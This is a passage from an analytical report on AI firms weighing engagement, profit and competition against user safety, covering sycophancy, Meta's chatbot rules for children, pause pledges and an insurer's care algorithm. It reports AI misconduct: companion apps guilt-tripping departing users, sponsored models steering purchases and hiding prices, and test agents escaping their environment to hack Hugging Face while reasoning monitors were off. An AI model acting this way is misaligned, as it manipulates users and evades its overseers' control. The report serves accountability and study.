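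Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI was again pursuing a metric much like the one that had favoured HH. Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company let users choose a friendlier personality. But in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT against the wishes of the model's most attached users, which suggests that loyalty was not its only concern.

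OpenAI reported that safe responses by one of its newer models, GPT-5.5 Instant, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others when it tested giving the model short summaries of safety-related context. These percentages don't show how many unsafe responses remain.

Outside testers were less satisfied with the version for teenagers. In October 2026, Common Sense Media found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Protections OpenAI had described were reportedly not working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). For example, alerts to parents did not arrive when they should have (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Unreliable alerts can be worse than none if parents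 relax because they think the alerts work.

### The people who read the worst chats

Some of OpenAI's safeguards depend on human reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also describes a small team that can ban accounts and reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others.

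No team of reviewers could read every conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Spending five minutes a week on each of them would take nearly 1,200 full-time reviewers. Software therefore has to choose most of the cases reviewers see, and the size of the team determines how many they can examine in time.

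OpenAI pays many people to read chats for a purpose other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that workers read users' prompts, some of them very personal, to improve the company's models. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, puts their number in the hundreds. Contractors rating answers can work from a sample, while safety reviewers need to find dangerous conversations quickly, but employing so many raters still makes it hard to argue that OpenAI couldn't afford a larger safety team.

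More reviewers wouldn't help if managers ignored them. Before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's conversations, and employees urged the company's leaders to warn the police. The leaders decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*. OpenAI had banned the account, and said it had not seen a credible and imminent plan. Reporting every violent conversation would send police to many people who pose no threat, such as novelists.

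Users also lose some privacy with every reviewer a company adds. OpenAI says it plans encryption that would stop even its own staff from reading most chats. Under this plan, automated checks would pass only the most serious cases to a small, vetted team. So a review team's small size alone doesn't show whether the company respects privacy or is unwilling to pay for more reviewers.

### Meta's rules for talking to children

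OpenAI and the Times disagree about how clearly testers warned of the flattery in HH. Meta's case leaves less room for dispute because the company put its rules in writing. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had considered what the limits should be. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

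Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. If that many departments reviewed the document and missed the error, that was at best a serious failure to check, though committees do sometimes approve long documents that few of their members have read closely. The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots spoke to children in this way.

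Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for introducing AI companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that. New Mexico's attorney general, who is suing Meta, cites internal messages and alleges that Zuckerberg also rejected limits safety staff wanted for minors. Meta says the state has quoted the documents selectively.

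Within about two weeks of the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or suicide with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. The speed of the first change suggests that Meta could easily have made it earlier.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Neither case shows how engagement-seeking behaviour affects users, because nobody has published a study that randomly assigned people to HH or to Meta's chatbots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports randomised experiments on one moment in a conversation, when the user says goodbye.

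The researchers first collected 1,200 farewells across six companion apps. Five apps responded with emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did, so a companion doesn't have to behave this way. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?" Others hinted at a secret or a new photograph, ignored the goodbye, or described the companion seizing the user's arm.

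The researchers then had about 3,300 American adults take part in controlled chats, in which some received a manipulative reply to their goodbye and others a neutral one. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though people normally write almost nothing at that point, so 14 times as much can still be a short exchange. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This undermines the usual argument that people's choice to keep chatting shows they value it, because the extra minutes would count as engagement even though people didn't value them.

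In a final experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. If people act on those intentions, making users feel guilty for leaving is short-sighted, because the app gains a few more minutes of use now but loses customers later. Needy and coercive replies provoked the strongest reactions, so a firm that planned further ahead might drop the guilt but keep hinting at secrets. That would be better for business but only slightly more honest.

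The experiments lasted minutes, so they can't show whether months of such farewells make anyone lonelier. That question matters because many users are deeply attached to their companions. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites earlier research by De Freitas in which about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. An outside audit also can't show whether a firm wrote these replies into its product or a model learned them from romantic fiction. A firm that measures session length might keep them either way.

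### When advertisers pay for the conversation

Advertising gives a firm a new reason to want long conversations. A subscriber on OpenAI's $8-a-month plan who chats twice as much costs more to serve but still pays $8. OpenAI also sells adverts on that plan and its free plan, and at first charged advertisers $60 per thousand views. At that price, about 133 views bring in as much as a month's subscription. OpenAI therefore gains when a user keeps typing, as long as an advert earns more than the answers around it cost to produce.

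OpenAI says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers can't see conversations, and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Free users can switch adverts off if they accept fewer daily messages. Meta went further in December 2025, when it began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing adverts and explained why in the New York Times. She feared that advertising income would give OpenAI growing reasons to override its own principles, though she didn't consider advertising wrong in itself and expected the first adverts to follow the company's rules. She was concerned because people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them. Eurasia Group,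 a political-risk consultancy, predicted that leading AI companies would copy social media's business model in 2026, faster and on a larger scale. OpenAI's advertising income has since grown quickly, but no public evidence shows that sponsors have changed ChatGPT's answers.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave models a sponsor and tested them in situations where the best answer for the user was not the most profitable one for the company. Most of the models favoured the company in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of trials. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up a sponsored option in 94%, and Qwen 3 Next concealed unfavourable prices in 24%.

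Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and the researchers created the conflicts, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT's adverts. OpenAI's stated policy is to keep sponsors out of the process that produces answers. The tests show that this policy matters, because a firm that gave its models information about who was paying couldn't rely on them to put the user first.

### A conflict of interest without any harm

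In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Lange (2026) argues that a firm can wrong its users through its interest in engagement even if nobody is harmed. Lange thinks developers owe people who rely on their assistants over weeks or months the same kind of duty, morally, as the fiduciary duty directors owe shareholders.

Lange's argument starts from the developer's power over users. The developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, and users can't inspect those decisions. Users also come to depend on the assistant as they confide in it and adapt it to their needs. Lange accepts that power and dependence aren't enough to make the developer a fiduciary, since employers have power over staff without being their fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also give an *undertaking* to act in someone's interest, on which that person reasonably relies.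 He argues that a developer gives one by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user, and that a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't cancel it.

A fiduciary must be loyal, and a conflict of interest can breach that duty whatever the result. Lange's example is a trustee who invests a trust's money in a business she personally profits from. She has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision made without that temptation. Similarly, a developer that lets how often users return shape its chatbot's personality would be disloyal even if every user ended up happier.

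He sorts measures by what they track. A tutoring company that trains its model on whether pupils can still do fractions a year later has no conflict of interest, because that measure tracks the pupils' benefit. Thumbs-up ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on them is at first a matter of competence. It becomes disloyalty if the firm knows the ratings are misleading but doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Using retention or income from users as a measure creates a conflict of interest from the start. On this account, adding thumbs-up data to GPT-4o's training was a mistake of competence, but any influence that users' daily return rate had on the choice of HH was a problem of loyalty.

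Lange says a developer should remove such a conflict if it can. If it can't, it should stop the conflict from influencing decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the model's behaviour, and by having outsiders review how it trains models. If that fails too, it must stop the conflicted activity.

If a conflict of interest is itself a breach, as Lange claims, then every business with repeat customers is arguably guilty of one. A physiotherapist who charges by the session profits if her patients recover slowly, yet few people think she wrongs them by practising. Lange replies that developers may make money and consider commercial factors, as long as they don't put their own interests above users'. That reply is hard to reconcile with his original claim. But the comparison also supports him, because professional rules and the possibility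 of a second opinion restrain the physiotherapist, while chatbot developers face few such restraints.

Another objection comes from the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen, who criticised a similar proposal for social media in 2019. They argued that directors who owe loyalty to shareholders can't also be loyal to users when the business profits from exploiting those users. American company law lets directors favour users in most decisions but doesn't require them to. Lange limits his proposal to assistants that people use over long periods, and offers it as a supplement to regulation.

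Lange's theory also restricts what firms may do for users' own good. He says a developer exceeds the authority that users gave it if it makes an assistant less agreeable merely because it thinks people ought to hear more criticism. GPT-5 differs because OpenAI had evidence that the old behaviour was hurting some people, but Lange would still have required advance notice and reasons. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after they protested.

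The most demanding part of Lange's account is a duty to find out whether users are being harmed. He argues that a developer that could detect a pattern of harm but doesn't look has failed its users, even if it could not have prevented the harm. A firm may therefore encrypt conversations to protect users' privacy, but not to avoid learning what it ought to know. Because the encryption system could be the same in both cases, he wants firms to record their reasons so that outsiders can review them.

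### Trade-offs, failures to look and errors

The flaw in HH's training looks like an honest error. Several changes interacted in a way that OpenAI's engineers hadn't foreseen, and the company reversed them within days and explained what had happened. Launching HH despite a warning was an error of judgement, which the company's reliance on usage figures made more likely. If internal messages showed that testers had clearly named the problem and that managers had launched anyway to get users to return daily, the launch would be a knowing trade-off.

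OpenAI knew about the sycophancy when it restored GG, since Altman had said publicly that the recent updates were too sycophantic. But on the available evidence, OpenAI accepted the flattery to get better maths, science and coding rather than to increase engagement.

OpenAI's worst failure was that it didn't look for harm to its users. It had a warning from 2020, a study linking heavy use to poor outcomes and a series of strange emails, yet it didn't test for sycophancy before launch or search conversations for signs of distress. This may not have been deliberate, and the company has since done much of what it had neglected. The chat-review team's backlog in 2026 is harder to excuse, because OpenAI now knows what those conversations can contain.

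Meta's rules come closest to a knowing sacrifice of users' wellbeing, because staff wrote down what a chatbot could say to a child and several departments approved it. The evidence that they did so for engagement comes largely from two unnamed people's accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted. Outsiders don't know whether the companion apps' manipulative farewells began by design or by accident. But the apps' makers have been able to read the results since 2025, so any firm whose app still tries to make users feel guilty for leaving has chosen either to continue or not to check.

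## Do AI firms keep safety promises that cost them something?

The makers of companion apps could let users say goodbye without pressuring them to stay. This would cost little and might even keep more users. The leading AI developers have promised to do things that would cost much more, such as stopping work on a model that has become too dangerous. Whether a developer keeps a promise is better evidence of how much it cares about safety than what it says beforehand, provided the promise costs something to keep. A developer that promises to publish what its model can do would probably do so anyway, because it wants customers to know.

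### Promises to the White House in 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to search their own models for dangerous faults, protect unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who report security flaws, but nobody arranged for anyone to check whether they kept these promises.

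In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. Two of the researchers answered the questions separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if documents it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

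The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Scores varied just as widely between promises.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 100% |
| Help people identify AI-made sound and pictures | 92% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
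| Share safety information with governments | 12.5% |

Every company kept the promise that also serves as advertising. The 92% average is inflated because half the companies make no AI-generated audio or images and mostly passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Protecting weights is expensive, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. Some of the signatories develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect. A company may also protect its weights well without disclosing how, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The 17% figure reflects what companies disclosed, so it probably understates how well they protected their weights.

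High scores can mislead too. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company also did things that conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, and the following August Reuters published Meta's rules allowing its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The scoring also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same without one.

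### A report card from a campaign group

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than promises. Seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, such as how they assess risks and govern themselves, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On a scale that runs to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored 0.88 and 0.87. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French developer Mistral (0.33) failed.

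Some of the 37 indicators reflect the institute's own campaigning. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both belong to a group of ten indicators that determines a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, which they did not have to do, these two could change a company's score by at most 0.14. That is too little to change the order of the top four, but it could easily have put Z.ai, which answered the survey, ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

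The panel's outlook may matter more than those two indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the seven reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add whatever controls they need. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not all. Mistral had signed an international pledge, agreed in Seoul in 2024, to set out how it would manage severe risks, but the institute found that it had still not published a safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Mistral could publish one with little effort and still let customers download its models.

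Both sets of scores put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both sets rely largely on what companies choose to publish and so favour those that publish a lot.

### How four developers weakened their pause pledges

The costliest promise in a safety framework is a *pause pledge*, a commitment to stop training or releasing models if they reach a stated level of danger before adequate safeguards are ready. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges.

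| Developer | Earlier promise | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if its models outgrew its ability to make them safe (2023) | Will consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do |
| OpenAI | Release nothing rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing anything rated "critical" (2023) | Still pauses at "critical", but may relax requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards |
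| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold if a model neared a danger level before safeguards were ready (2024) | Releases a model once an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| Meta | Stop developing a model whose "critical" risk it could not reduce (2025) | Its chief AI officer can ask for more tests or safeguards, or approve release |

The companies mostly gave the same reason. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. OpenAI said a rival's reckless release would already have changed the danger to the public. Google said its precautions protect society much less if others don't take them too. One of the institute's reviewers thought all the developers now held that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

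Developers who compare each new model with its rivals can justify every release while the total danger keeps growing. Suppose an amateur has a 1% chance of making a dangerous virus without AI and a 2% chance with the best model on sale. A developer's new model would raise that to 2.2%. This is more than double the chance without AI but only a tenth higher than the chance with the best existing model, so the developer releases it. The next developer then uses 2.2% as its baseline. If each release raises the chance by another tenth, it passes 4% after eight releases, although no single release adds more than 0.4 percentage points.

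Anthropic's current policy allows this kind of comparison, but if it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve. This gives the trustees a say over releases that they otherwise lack, but it depends on a policy that Anthropic has rewritten several times. xAI's framework was already weak, because it allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks found in testing and doesn't specify who decides.

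These companies published the new versions of their promises, which treats the public better than quietly ignoring the old ones. Anthropic can also say that it had hoped other developers and governments would adopt similar rules, and that they had not done so by 2026. But everybody in the industry knew in 2023 that pausing might put a company behind its rivals. A pause pledge was useful because it was meant to hold even then, and a company that drops the pledge because of competition takes away that assurance.

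### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported at the time, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

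The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still keep the promise through its other safety teams. It says it is now spending significantly more computing power on monitoring its models, but outsiders would need figures to tell whether that is close to what it promised.

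### What OpenAI knew before its agents broke out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack anyone. Whether OpenAI was careless depends on what it knew beforehand. Much of the record comes from OpenAI itself, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report it released the same day.

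| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal service | Closed one weakness, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
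| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led investigators to OpenAI's own agents | Began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made a public statement |

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI discovered the attack about a week after it happened. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. By this account, several groups each saw part of the problem, but nobody put the parts together. The company accepts that some of the early signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

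OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs with software that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of trouble, but it had not switched the software on for these tests. Doing so would probably have helped, since OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company has since made such monitoring compulsory for tests of models this capable, so it was evidently practical.

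A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), makes the failure look less like an accident. Months before the break-in, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no new security measures. The Times saw the messages but did not name the employees.

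*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every security report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and recognises that it must improve faster. In that account, he did not dispute the emails. OpenAI is one of only two developers in the institute's index with a published whistleblowing policy, but such a policy helps employees raise an alarm and does not oblige executives to act on it.

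When OpenAI released a chatbot update in 2025 that flattered users, people disputed how clearly testers had described the fault. In this case, employees apparently named the missing precaution, and executives responded by citing the release schedule. If the report is accurate, the executives knowingly accepted weaker monitoring to release sooner, though that doesn't mean they foresaw an attack on another company. Publishing the full emails would help settle how specific the warning was.

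Outside investigators have not been able to settle the question. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour, and gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR praised this as an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. The US senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and said it was reckless to keep testing after staff had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Several state attorneys general have also told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

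Other developers besides OpenAI have had agents escape. Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests, and Google has reported a similar escape. OpenAI has reported the most incidents, including six more in September under a new reporting policy (The Irish Times, *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’*, 2026). This may be because its models behave worse, or because it looks harder for incidents and discloses more of them. If critics judge developers only by how many incidents they report, every developer has a reason to stop reporting them.

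### A pledge that OpenAI kept

A month after the break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which it had promised in its framework to pause development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

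OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back some larger training runs for future versions of the model until 28 August, when it restarted the biggest under new security rules. The company says the work caused significant costs and delays. It also moved staff to security and safety. Staff had been free to let the test continue on 27 June, but OpenAI has since told those who respond to the most serious alerts to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

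So the weakened framework still had some effect a month after the institute's reviewers criticised it. But OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and the pause doesn't show what it would do without a scandal. The company also delayed its stock-market listing, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported, though its heavy losses may have given it a financial reason to wait.

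Anthropic did not pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into real systems during testing. Those incidents may have been less serious than OpenAI's, but they show that Anthropic's safeguards had also failed.

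### Checking Anthropic's account of itself

Anthropic's policy now depends heavily on the company's reports on its own risks, which it produces every three to six months. Outsiders review these reports, which gives the public some way to find out if they are wrong. METR's review of the August report, published in November 2026, found that the report had understated how much Anthropic's AI progress was accelerating. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

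Faster progress leaves less time to notice a danger and build safeguards against it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the level of AI-accelerated progress at which its policy calls for extra precautions, although it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The August report understated the pace, which suited Anthropic because a slower pace makes its precautions look more adequate. The error may have been honest, since the pace was changing quickly and is hard to measure. Anthropic deserves credit for giving a critic access to its data and letting it publish an unwelcome conclusion. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

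### From refusing military work to seeking it

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025, citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. OpenAI banned military uses until January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic once had similar bans. By 2026 all four companies were seeking defence work.

People who believe that a democracy needs AI to defend itself will see this as a change for the better, so it isn't evidence of indifference to harm in the way that skipping a safety test is. But it bears on whether companies keep their promises, because all four gave up a restriction as the market it closed off became more valuable, and no law or customer could hold them to it.

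Anthropic then gave up some of that business, a contract with the US Defense Department, because the department demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic had wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatens its sales to other military contractors. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

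Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest case of a leading developer accepting a loss to keep a restriction it could have dropped. xAI, by contrast, has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints". The refusal may have helped Anthropic attract researchers and customers who choose it for its principles, and its revenue kept growing quickly. But its executives could not have known that beforehand, and a company that cared only about money would have found it easier to accept the terms.

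The restriction was also narrow. A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, reportedly killed about 120 children. Reports have linked Claude to the targeting system the military used, though nobody has shown that Claude contributed to the strike. When journalists pressed Amodei, he said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. His answer shows a weakness in such promises, because a developer can't tell whether a customer has broken its restrictions if it can't see how the customer uses its model.

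### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic also offered its Mythos model to selected partners first instead of releasing it to the public. Mythos could find previously unknown security flaws and write programs to exploit them without human help. The institute's index reports that the model found thousands of such flaws, in virtually every major operating system and web browser, and that a run could cost less than $50. A general release would have brought in more customers, but it could also have made those attacks affordable to almost anyone before software makers had time to repair the flaws.

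This kind of restraint has business advantages. A model too dangerous to sell freely is a striking advertisement for its developer, and serving a small group of users takes less of the computing power that Anthropic was renting at high prices. If hackers had used Mythos to rob banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and lost the customers who trust it most. These benefits don't make the decision less useful to the public, but they make it weaker evidence that Anthropic would hold back a model when doing so brought no such benefits.

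The delay was also fairly short. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model with added safeguards, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Later restrictions also covered OpenAI's Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI now releases some models to selected partners first, so the practice has spread beyond Anthropic, the company with the most obvious reason to advertise its caution.

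### New promises with deadlines

The Trump administration has since obtained its own voluntary commitments through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) Reuters (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

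Five of the six also signed the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues had criticised as vague and impossible for the public to check. A dated promise to hire an auditor is a clear improvement. That part of the accord requires little extra work from Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have safety teams. SpaceX has more to do, because the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which SpaceX owns.

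An audit will be much more useful if the auditor can see internal warnings like those OpenAI's employees sent, and can publish its findings. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards arrive, so they may choose them before anyone has settled what the audits will cover.

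## How businesses behave when they deploy AI on other people

An auditor who examines OpenAI or Anthropic won't see what happens when an insurer, landlord or employer uses software on people who had no say in choosing it. Someone who dislikes a companion app can delete it, but a patient can't choose which program estimates how long she needs care, and a job applicant may never learn that software ranked her below someone else.

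A deployer can also profit from its software's mistakes. Suppose an insurer uses a program to predict how many days each patient will need in a nursing home, at $500 a day, and pays for only that many days. The program predicts ten days too many for 100 patients and ten days too few for another 100. The overestimates cost the insurer $500,000 and the underestimates save it $500,000. If 20 of the patients whose coverage ended too soon appeal and win, the insurer still keeps $400,000. Managers who review spending will soon investigate the overlong stays, but the accounts won't show the short ones as a problem. If managers fix only the errors that cost the insurer money, the remaining errors will all cut stays short, even though nobody intended that.

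### Insurers and the nursing-home algorithm

More than 30 million older Americans get their Medicare cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care. Stays in nursing homes and rehabilitation hospitals, where patients recover after leaving an ordinary hospital, are among the more expensive services it covers.

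Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man with a UnitedHealth plan, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped covering his care while he was recovering and, despite appeals on his behalf, did not pay for the care he received afterward. He has since died, and his estate leads a lawsuit that began in November 2023. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth admits the injury, the appeals and the unpaid care, but denies that it owes anything.

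The families allege that UnitedHealth let a program called nH Predict override doctors' judgement despite knowing that it "has a 90% error rate", according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). No court has tested that figure, and error rates of this kind depend heavily on which cases are counted, because patients with strong claims are more likely to appeal. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays another allegation, from the health news site STAT, that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the length the program projected, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay.

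According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. That could be true even if STAT is right, because a doctor can sign every refusal while the staff who advise her are trying to hit a target set by the program. People also tend to neglect what their employer doesn't measure.

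The best evidence of what insurers knew comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating its reviews. In early 2021 one of its committees learned that a new model had made reviews faster and increased refusals ("an increase in adverse determination rate"). According to the minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, and the committee tentatively approved the model a month later. That explanation may be right, since a hurried reviewer can overlook a reason to refuse. In December 2022 a working group explored how to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals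 would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to withdraw bad refusals before they harmed patients, or to refuse the patients least likely to appeal.

CVS calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by refusing requests for inpatient care. Some of those savings came from refusing unnecessary care, as an insurer is supposed to do. But when CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals", it found that the model could reduce profits by approving too many cases that the company thought should be refused. In 2022 it shelved a plan that would have made care easier to get by requiring fewer advance approvals, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

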